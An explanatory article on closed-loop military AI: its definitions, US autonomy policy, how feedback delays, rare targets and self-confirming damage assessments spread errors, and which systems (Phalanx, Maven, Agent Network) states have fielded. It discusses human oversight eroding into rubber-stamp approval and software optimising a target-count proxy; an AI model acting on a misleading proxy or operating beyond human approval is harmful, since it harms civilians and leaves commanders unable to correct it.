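# Closed-loop military AI: what it is, why states want it, and how far it could take them

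## What is a closed-loop military AI system?

A closed-loop military AI system observes a situation, chooses an action, carries it out, measures the result and uses it to choose the next action, with little or no human decision in between. An old and narrow example is a ship's gun that fires at an incoming missile, tracks its own rounds by radar and corrects its aim. A much broader example would be software that moves drones from one part of a front to another based on its own damage reports. In both cases, a state supplies the money, the data and the authority to use force.

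The full phrase "closed-loop state-backed military AI" is not an established term. It does not appear in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, has entries for autonomous weapons, swarms and command and control, but none for "closed loop". The phrase is still useful because most of the established terms classify systems by who decides to attack, and do not specify whether the result of one action drives the next.

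The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering. A heater on a timer runs in an open loop because it turns on at six and off at eight whatever the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by reading the temperature, comparing it with the setting, switching the heater on or off, and then reading the temperature again to determine what the heater does next. A closed loop requires a measurement of the system's own effect and a way for that measurement to affect the next action, but it doesn't require intelligence. Saying that a thermostat or a weapon "decides" means only that it picks one action over another.

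### The kill chain and the OODA loop

Armed forces have their own terms for the same functions. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to judging the effect of an attack on it. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act, repeat) is a model of decision-making in conflict by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Their steps correspond roughly to the thermostat's as follows.

| Function | Thermostat | Kill chain | OODA loop |
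|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Reads the temperature | Find, fix, track | Observe, orient |
| Decide | Compares it with the setting | Target | Decide |
| Act | Switches the boiler | Engage | Act |
| Measure | Reads the temperature again | Assess | The next "observe" |

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes six steps for dealing with targets that turn up during an operation. In "find", sensors detect something that may be a target. In "fix", staff point more sensors at it to confirm its identity and exact location. In "track", they watch it continuously, and if they lose it they have to go back to "fix" and perhaps to "find". Most of the deliberation happens in "target", which can be the longest step. Staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon that suits the effect they want,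 and obtain approval. In "engage", they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. In "assess", sensors collect information about the strike, and staff compare the result with what they wanted and may recommend a second attack.

That recommendation turns the chain into a loop. In the doctrine, an analyst reads the imagery and a commander orders another strike. A closed-loop AI system replaces these people with software. The US Air Force announced a revision of its targeting publication in the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), and the account above follows the previous edition. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cited Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents that the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April that allows more use of AI in designating targets.

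Boyd's model, unlike the thermostat, includes an opponent. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), several generations of American doctrine have drawn on his idea that success often goes to the side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately. One reason feedback in war can go wrong is that the enemy tries to fool the system, which is also why Boyd's "orient" step, interpreting sensor data, matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses his loop to show where software that advises commanders fits. The software sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation for "observe" and "orient", then ranks courses of action for "decide", while people carry out "act". To close the loop, software has to carry out "act" as well and then return to "observe".

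### Three loops that close separately

Software can do this at different scales. The engagement loop runs within a single attack or defence and lasts seconds to minutes. The campaign loop sets priorities, assigns forces and revises plans over hours to weeks. The learning loop uses data from operations to retrain or adjust the system itself. A state can close any one of these loops without closing the others.

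The best-known closed engagement loop belongs to Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends American warships at close range. According to the US Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, then performs its own kill assessment. These steps make up nearly the whole kill chain, and a single mount carries them all out. This loop contains a faster one, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as "closed-loop fire control". The radar tracks both the incoming missile and the outgoing rounds, and the gun corrects its aim to bring the two together.

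Almost every guided weapon does some aim correction of this kind. A homing missile measures its own error and steers many times a second, even when a pilot chose the target and fired. The definition would be too broad if steering were enough, so the loop must also include a choice about using force or directing forces: which target to attack, whether to fire, whether to fire again, or where to send the aircraft. Phalanx qualifies because of its kill assessment, not its aim correction.

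The Air Force's tasking cycle closes the campaign loop, but it is slow and involves many people. Each air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions, normally covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Staff usually work on five orders at once: one under assessment, one in execution, one in production, one in detailed planning, and one still having its objectives set. Assessment comes last and may lag, since it depends on collecting and analysing intelligence. Planners who start an order on Monday are therefore writing it for Thursday at the earliest, while Monday's damage reports are still coming in.

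Learning loops are the least visible. The Brookings glossary lists a "feedback loop with continuous training and updates" as the last stage of an AI system's life. A closed learning loop would put the updated software straight back into use, but American policy keeps people in the loop. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data, and requires the changes to be tested too.

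The boundary between campaign and learning loops is less firm in systems built from AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and remember what they have done. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a lasting memory changes from week to week, so it is no longer the same system that was tested, even if nobody has declared an update. An agent that runs a campaign loop may therefore also close a small learning loop, whether or not its owners meant it to.

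### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military AI use "the loop" in another sense that is easy to confuse with this one. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who use "the loop" to mean an algorithmic decision-making process. "Human in the loop" then describes a person's place in that process, whether or not the process uses feedback.

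A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve each action, and on the loop if they watch the system and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. *Warfare* (2026) gives two everyday examples. A pistol's user is in the loop because the pistol fires only when someone pulls the trigger, while a driver using cruise control is on the loop because they can take over whenever necessary. The paper also argues that the difference between being on the loop and out of it is generally one of degree. Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, a missile-defence system, may both allow for human control, but nobody can monitor and react as fast as the machines do.

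A stop button puts a person on the loop only if they have time to press it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If a sailor needs two seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun, it will have fired up to 150 rounds.

The two senses of "loop" are connected because a person in the loop breaks the automatic path from measurement to next action. The system is then no longer closed in the sense used here, however sophisticated its software. The path stays intact when a person is on the loop or out of it. But removing people does not by itself create feedback, and a buried mine, for example, operates without a person but has no feedback loop.

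### The Pentagon's definitions and the quarrel over them

Directive 3000.09 divides weapons by who selects the target, and never uses the phrase "in the loop". An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. It may still find and track potential targets, time its own shot and home in unaided, as long as a person chooses the target.

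Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is loose partly because an operator can satisfy the directive by picking out a formation of tanks without looking at the individual vehicles, though few people would say that the operator approved each shot. The Pentagon also counts a supervised weapon as autonomous, while *Warfare* reserves the label "lethal autonomous weapons" for systems out of the loop, so two people can agree on the facts about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

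The directive defines an operator as a person, so it matters little that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the change, which could otherwise be read as letting a machine supervise a machine.

The term "specific target group" is harder to interpret. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example and rules out a general class, such as a model of tank. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. The directive's wording does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. If it may, software determines which tanks belonged to the group, which is hard to tell apart from selecting targets.

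The definitions depend on how a system is used as well as how it is engineered. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop" and says the drone could fly a whole mission by itself. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone can therefore operate autonomously but is used as a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change of orders could move it from one category to the other overnight. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026.

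### What state backing adds

A private company can write the software for any of these loops, but it cannot by itself ensure that the software has a significant effect in a war. A state-backed system is one that a government owns, funds or directs. The government contributes three things that are hard to get elsewhere.

The state contributes data that others can't lawfully access. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which, as Richard and colleagues describe it, AI agents will continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The state also contributes computing power and the steady money to run it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the Pentagon planned to make the Maven Smart System, Palantir's commercial platform for targeting and mission control,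 a "program of record", a status that brings stable state funding. Every American combatant command already used it.

Legal authority to use force is the one part of a closed-loop system that a firm cannot buy. Under Air Force doctrine, the joint force commander passes authority to engage targets to the air component commander, who may delegate it as far down as the crew flying the mission. For certain sensitive targets, the authority may rest with someone above the joint force commander. Closed-loop software needs a place in this chain of delegation because an official must decide in advance what it may do without further approval.

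Military posture means what forces a state has, where they are, how ready they are and who may order them to act. A system can change posture without firing a shot, by moving aircraft forward, raising the readiness of a missile battery or giving a lower command the authority to fire. A definition limited to the use of weapons would exclude these changes, even though a rival may react to them as strongly as to an attack.

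### Testing the definition

Three other kinds of system are easy to mistake for a closed-loop system. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but it need not find out what its attack did. Ukrainian intelligence described the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target), as autonomous, and it can reportedly go from detection to attack without an operator. It destroys itself on impact, so it has no next action to choose. A decision-support system recommends targets or plans and leaves the order to a person. An automatic tripwire gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. The retired American general Ross Coffman told Schogol, a Pentagon reporter for the news site Task & Purpose, that America's adversaries were developing a gun that fires when an AI sensor detects movement. That weapon is an automatic tripwire unless it also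 checks what its shot did and acts on the result.

Wood and colleagues want researchers and officials to name the system they mean rather than debate "AI" in general, because an objection to one type often does not hold for another. Four cases show the boundaries between types.

**A landmine** is an open-loop system because it explodes when it senses pressure, but doesn't measure the result or choose what to do next. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines by name, though its phrase about selecting and engaging targets might seem to cover them if read literally.

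**A ship's close-in defence gun** qualifies as closed-loop at the scale of a single engagement. Phalanx, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, senses, fires, assesses the result and continues from there. Whether it counts as AI is doubtful. On the definition that Wood and colleagues adopt, an AI system can learn from data and improve its own behaviour, which Phalanx hardly does, since engineers wrote its rules decades ago. Its loop is also open at the scale of a campaign, because the gun doesn't control where the ship sails or what the fleet does after the missile is gone.

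**A targeting tool whose every output a person approves** is not a closed-loop system, however much work it does. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's promise that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". As long as that holds, damage reports can affect the next strike only through a person, and the tool is decision support. This classification assumes that the person makes a real decision. If people approve the list without reviewing it, the system is closed-loop in practice, even if official documents still describe it as decision support.

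**A planning agent that reassigns drones after reading its own damage reports** counts as closed-loop at the scale of the campaign. Suppose it sends thirty drones to a river crossing, reads from their cameras that the bridge is down, and moves twenty of them to a rail yard without an officer's approval. If a pilot approves every shot, each drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, and the system includes no autonomous weapons. But the agent still determines where the force goes and which targets the pilots see. If an officer had to sign each reassignment, the agent would count as decision support instead.

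Unlike Phalanx, which is an autonomous weapon with no campaign loop, the agent has a campaign loop but is not an autonomous weapon, and existing policy covers it much less. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and according to Just Security it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations would fall. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to software for operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". He said planners had moved on from proposing a single kill chain to asking the software which targets to attack and with what, and then having it build the kill chains.

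## What changes when the loop is closed?

Unlike an open loop, a closed loop can correct its own mistakes. But it also uses bad measurements to choose its next action, so an error that would have spoiled one attack can spoil many later ones. Whether the loop corrects errors or spreads them depends mostly on how late the measurements arrive, how rare the targets are, where the damage reports come from and what the system counts as success.

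### Correction and delay

Take the planning agent that reassigns drones after reading its own reports, and suppose that one sector of the front is suddenly 100 drones short. In every cycle the agent reads the latest figure it has for the shortage and sends drones to cover part of it:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x is the error, meaning the shortage of drones, t counts the cycles, k is the strength of the response, and d is the number of cycles before a measurement reaches the agent. If k is 0.8, the agent sends enough drones to cover 80% of the measured shortage. If d is 2, that measurement is two cycles old. A negative x means that the sector has too many drones.

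| Cycle | Shortage, no delay | Shortage, delay of 1 | Shortage, delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 |
| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 129 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |

The three columns differ only in the age of the reports. Without a delay, the shortage is almost gone after three cycles. With a delay of one cycle, the agent sends a second batch of 80 drones before it learns that the first has arrived, so it overshoots. Each swing is smaller than the last, though, and the numbers settle. With a delay of two cycles, it sends three batches of 80 to cover a shortage of 100. It then pulls too many back, and the swings grow until the sector is 215 drones short at cycle 10 and about 320 over at cycle 15.

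With a delay of d cycles, the loop settles only if k is above zero and below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this result to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. The upper limit falls as the delay grows, from 2 with no delay to 1 at one cycle, about 0.62 at two and 0.15 at ten.

The limit on correction strength depends on how many cycles the delay lasts, so faster decisions don't help much if the damage reports stay slow. An agent that replans once a day on day-old reports can use any strength k below 1. If it replans every ten minutes but the reports still take a day, the delay becomes 144 cycles and the limit drops to about 0.011. The agent can safely correct only about 1% of the error at a time, so it recovers little faster over a whole day than it did before. If the engineers leave k at 0.8, the force it controls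 will repeatedly overcorrect in one direction and then the other.

Damage reports in war are often slow. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that the Pentagon could not collect and pass on damage assessments in time during the 1991 Gulf War. Pilots said they could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether someone had already destroyed it. The Phalanx gun avoids this delay because its radar readings are only a fraction of a second old.

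The equation is crude, and a sensible planner would subtract the drones already on their way. It could then respond more strongly to a shortage without overshooting. But this assumes that the drones will arrive and that the shortage will stay where it is. An enemy can make both assumptions wrong, especially if its own software is reacting at the same time.

### Rare targets

Suppose that a system scans 100,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 100 are valid military targets, and that its classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds of object. It flags 99 of the 100 valid targets, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects, or 999. About 91% of its 1,098 flags are therefore false, although a commander who hears "99% accurate" may expect only 1% to be.

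The problem is that targets are rare, so better intelligence about where to look helps a great deal. If analysts first narrow the search to 1,000 objects that include all 100 targets, the same classifier raises only 9 false alarms, and 92% of its flags are correct. An accuracy figure for a targeting system therefore means little unless we also know what share of the objects it examines are valid targets.

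A closed loop lowers that share as it runs, because a successful campaign leaves fewer valid targets to find. After the system has destroyed 90 of the 100, it finds about 10 valid targets per scan and as many false ones as before. The share of flags that are correct falls from 9% to 1% in the wide search, and from 92% to about half in the narrow search. If the classifier cannot tell a wreck from a working tank, it will flag the wrecks as well. So the longer a system that attacks whatever it flags runs, the larger the share of its damage that falls on the wrong things, even if its software stays the same.

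The American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, reached something like this point. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Cooper, who heads US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Cooper could report this, but a loop with a fixed threshold for flagging targets will go on producing them, and a loop with a quota to fill would have to lower the threshold.

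The assumed 99% is also generous when the model operates outside its training conditions. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They call this brittleness, meaning that performance can fall quickly after changes that a person would expect not to matter.

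### Damage reports that repeat the mistake

False positives would matter less if the system detected them afterwards. Suppose it attacks all 1,098 objects and then assesses the results. It records the 99 strikes on valid targets as successes. But if the assessment relies on the same imagery and the same model of what a target looks like, it will repeat many of the original errors. A farm lorry that resembled a missile launcher before the strike may well resemble a burnt launcher afterwards.

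If the assessment records strikes on 80% of the wrongly flagged targets as successes, it adds about 799 wrong entries to the 99 right ones. The file then holds 898 confirmed hits, of which 89% are wrong. It shows that 82% of the strikes succeeded, when only 9% hit a valid target.

The learning loop then trains on this file, which contains eight wrong examples of a "valid target" for every right one, so retraining teaches the classifier that lorries of that kind are launchers. If this doubles the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the next scan flags 1,998 invalid objects along with the 99 valid ones, and the correct share of flags drops from 9% to under 5%. The success rate on paper barely changes, from 82% to 81%, so anyone who watched only that number would conclude that the update had made no difference.

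An assessment that used different evidence from the classifier would break the cycle. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false flags, about 10 of the 109 confirmed hits would be wrong, and the 989 rejected strikes would give the engineers a clear warning. The assessment needn't be especially sophisticated, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this danger in general terms. When the effects of a strike pass through the same data systems that informed the decision, outcomes are "inferred rather than directly observed", and commanders may judge a system by how well its outputs agree with each other. The paper argues this without a measured case, but the conditions for one exist. According to Defense One (2026), the Maven Smart System generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage. *AI Plays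 Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. People still check the work between these steps, though how much they catch is a separate question. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes analysts who validate the software's labels and users who watch the effects of a strike through live sensor feeds.

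An older example, which did not involve AI, comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The manager of the Patriot missile-defence programme said afterwards that it had succeeded against 70% of Iraq's Scud missiles. GAO found that one of the two documents behind this figure covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, and assumed that a Scud was destroyed unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground. Searches varied in thoroughness, so a warhead that nobody found could count as a kill. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reported strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a disabled Scud, for about 9% of engagements, and weaker evidence for another 16%. The true rate is unknown because the Army did not collect the data. A system that learned from the 70% figure would have had no signal that it needed to change.

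The first claims of damage to Iran's military were also far too high, though nobody has shown that software produced them. On 8 April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the bombing had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that in early May American intelligence agencies judged that Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz and still had about 70% of its prewar missiles. President Trump was saying at the time that 18 or 19% were left.

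Part of the explanation is that American forces had few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so they sealed the entrances of many sites and left the missiles inside. A picture of a collapsed entrance shows that the site was hit, but not what happened to the missiles. Iran reopened most of the sites. The agencies corrected the assessment about a month after the ceasefire by combining satellite images with other kinds of intelligence. In a month, a system that replanned every ten minutes would go through more than 4,000 cycles.

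An error can also enter before any classifier runs. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians by O'Connor's count. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base years after it became a school. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. However the school came to be targeted, a damage assessment that compared the rubble with the same map would have recorded a successful strike on a military building.

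### Counting targets in place of winning

All of this assumes that the state's goal is to hit valid targets. Usually the goal is something else, such as reopening a shipping lane or making an enemy give up. The number of targets struck is a proxy that is easy to count and that planners hope tracks progress toward that goal.

The best-known military proxy is the body count of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had brought statistical management methods from Ford. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that holding territory meant little in that war, so the number of enemy dead came to stand for progress. Units inflated the figure to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of progress, because it did not show how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting. A later history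 by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

That 2% means that nearly all the commanders distrusted the number and could at least allow for this when they gave orders. Software that maximises a count makes no such allowance. It can go wrong even when every entry in its report is true. Suppose that a system has 100 bombs, and that destroying a parked lorry takes one bomb and destroying a buried missile base takes twenty. If its score is the number of targets destroyed, it will choose 100 lorries over five bases.

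American officials presented the Iran campaign in these terms. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it as "13,000 targets in 38 days", Breaking Defense reported. Washington demanded that Iran abandon nuclear enrichment, surrender its uranium and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and in late November Iran was still attacking tankers there. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They don't assess whether more strikes bring victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused hitting more targets with winning. If he is right, people chose the wrong measure and the software did roughly what they had asked. A closed campaign loop would use that measure in every later decision.

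In the Strait of Hormuz, a military campaign could score well on a proxy and still fail in its aim. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) that a single drone hitting a ship is enough to stop insurers from covering the tankers. If Iran had 2,000 such drones and an air campaign destroyed 1,900 of them, commanders could report 95% success, but the remaining 100 drones could still keep the strait closed.

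Numbers can still be useful. Gallitelli, who is otherwise sceptical, cites the historian Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, in which force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates helped explain who won. Historians could identify the winners of those battles afterwards. A proxy is easier to trust for a battle than for a whole war, where the result may depend on what a government or an insurer decides.

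### When feedback works

The case for closing the loop is that human staffs also wait for late reports, misidentify rare targets and believe their own damage claims, and they correct these problems more slowly than a closed-loop system would. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the 1991 air campaign, found six years after the war that the Pentagon and manufacturers had made many claims about their best weapons that were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. Good feedback could have exposed some of those errors during the bombing.

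The legal scholar Kwik makes the most careful argument for this kind of feedback in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025). The paper's main example is a hypothetical drone that, from one angle only, mistakes civilians for targets because of a pattern in their traditional clothing. Testing missed the fault, and several platoons encounter it separately. Suppose there are twenty platoons and each sees one such death a month. Any single platoon might put it down to bad luck, but a system that pooled their reports would have four or five matching cases within a week and could warn every platoon or ground the drones. Kwik accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable but argues that repeats can often be avoided.

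The evidence on speed is already strong. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, ten times what was possible before, and says the software does this without loss of rigour. There is much less evidence on accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, no one can tell whether targeting has become better or worse as it has become faster.

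Feedback improves a system only when a measurement independent of the decision arrives in time, the environment changes little between cycles, and the aim can be measured. War undermines some of these conditions more than others.

Independent measurement becomes scarce and slow when the loop is closed, but a state can still pay for separate sensors, separate analysts and people on the ground. The Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia shows why an independent source is valuable. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's tracking calculation grew less accurate the longer its computer ran, and after more than 100 hours it was looking for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The battery's own data could not reveal the drift. Israeli data had pointed to a loss of accuracy two weeks earlier, but the warning did not lead to a repair in time. Annett and Giordano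 (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, ask for warnings that people can recognise and act on before the consequences arrive, and for a record of outcomes that others can audit.

War rarely leaves an environment stable. Engineers can make a road easier for a self-driving car by adding clear signs and removing clutter, but Kwik points out that they can rarely do this to a battlefield, where an enemy is looking for whatever confuses the software. If a state freezes the model, its behaviour stays easier to predict, but the enemy has time to learn how to fool it. Letting the model keep learning allows it to adapt, as a spam filter does, but then nobody can be sure what it will do next week. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that repeatedly tuning a model to one theatre can make it worse in places where it used to work, and that such failures are hard to detect.

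Whether the aim can be measured depends on the loop. A ship's gun is meant to stop an incoming missile, and radar can confirm within seconds that it has, over a stretch of sea where little else is moving. No comparable instrument can confirm that a campaign has achieved its aim. Even the number of missiles Iran had left was still uncertain in November 2026, when American officials put it at up to 2,500 and said it was difficult to track, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

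## How much of the loop have states closed so far?

Warships and air-defence batteries have run closed engagement loops for decades. In nearly every other publicly known system, a human step still separates the result of one strike from the order for the next, although software now does much more of the work before and after that step.

Some of these systems are in service, while others have appeared only in exercises or simulations. For a third group, the only public evidence is a purchase request or a minister's speech.

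| System | Status | What the machine does | What a person decides | Where results go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's gun (US) | Fielded | Every step from finding the missile to checking the kill | When to switch it on or stop it | Straight into the next burst |
| Maven Smart System, targeting software (US) | Fielded | Proposes targets, matches weapons, helps to assess damage | Each strike | Into new target lists, which people review |
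| Agent Network, planning agents (US) | Launched June 2026 | Scans intelligence and presents options | Which option to order | Not public |
| Drones with terminal guidance (Ukraine) | Fielded | Follow a marked target and steer into it | The target | Into video archives and later software |
| Norinco's precision strike system (China) | Used in an exercise | Sends out drones, tracks targets, plans strikes | The command to fire | Into follow-up strikes |
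| Battalion staff agent (China) | Tested in simulation, reportedly deployed | Sorts reports, points out dangers and gaps | All orders | Into the agent's memory |

### Missile defence

Phalanx, a warship's last line of defence, can run by itself. So can Aegis, the combat system that American destroyers use against missiles farther out. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that officers set the firing criteria for Aegis in advance. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets them unless the crew steps in. Scharre counted at least thirty countries with defensive weapons supervised in this way.

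Feedback lets a battery use fewer interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, independent of the other shots. If a battery always fires two interceptors at each missile, it stops 91% of missiles and uses 200 interceptors against 100 of them. If it fires one, checks the result, and fires again only after a miss, it still stops 91% but uses about 130. Checking takes time, though, and a battery facing a fast missile at short range may have to fire both at once. The check also has to be accurate. If the radar records one miss in ten as a kill, about 11 missiles in 100 get through instead of 9.

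People have kept control over these loops mainly by keeping them small. The crew decides when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at.

### Maven and the war against Iran

In Project Maven, which began in 2017, the Pentagon and Google used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in surveillance data, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). This covered little more than the "find" step of the kill chain. The project's successor, the Maven Smart System, now covers the steps from finding targets to matching weapons to them and assessing damage. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has integrated Anthropic's language model Claude into the system to analyse intelligence and help rank potential targets.

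Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, swore in a court case that AI had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days of the Iran campaign, according to *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026). This is the most formal statement about AI in the campaign, but the passage Schogol quoted doesn't name Maven, so other software may have contributed.

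CSIS counted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Stanley elsewhere gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days. Combined with the Stanley figure above, these imply about 1,000 targets on the first day, 330 a day for the next three days and 320 a day for the remaining 34. These rates are rough, because the counts may not use the same rules. Planners can draw up a long target list before a war starts, so a fast first day requires no feedback. The later pace is better evidence of what the software can do, because by then staff had to find new targets and decide which old ones to hit again.

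The sworn figure also comes to roughly one munition per target. If the round numbers are roughly right, the first four days included few repeat strikes, which is where damage assessment would have made the most visible difference. Maven's speed in proposing targets is therefore much better documented than its use of strike results.

Former commanders describe the software as an aid to analysis. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command until 2019, told Schogol that his staff had often left intelligence unused because they had too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. Maven is on the supporting side as long as people really decide on each strike. But one program already proposes targets and processes damage reports, so the campaign loop stays open largely because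 of an order requiring human approval, which a government can change much faster than it can build software.

### From "AI-first" to Autonomous Warfare Command

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", two of which bear directly on the loop. Agent Network, which concerns the campaign loop, is meant to produce AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up the learning loop by tying simulation more closely to development and operations, so that lessons pass quickly between them.

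The strategy is a statement of intent, and the systems that followed have so far been more limited. In a press release of 25 June, which Richard and colleagues cite, the Pentagon presented Agent Network as a transformation of "battle management and targeting", but its agents only offer options to commanders. An earlier project, Thunderforge, is limited in the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes it as a platform of language-model agents supplied by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft from March 2025. American commands in the Pacific and Europe piloted it for war games and theatre-level plans, with human oversight built in. According to Breaking Defense, the wider effort to connect all the services' sensors and headquarters, known as CJADC2, also aims to give staffs virtual assistants and leave the commanders in place.

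*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that would go further, in which a language-model agent inside a battle-management system like Anduril's Lattice is told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent divides this into tasks such as surveillance and interception, and reorders them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person to revise the list. If it could also send the aircraft, it would be running a campaign loop. The Pentagon has not announced a system with that authority.

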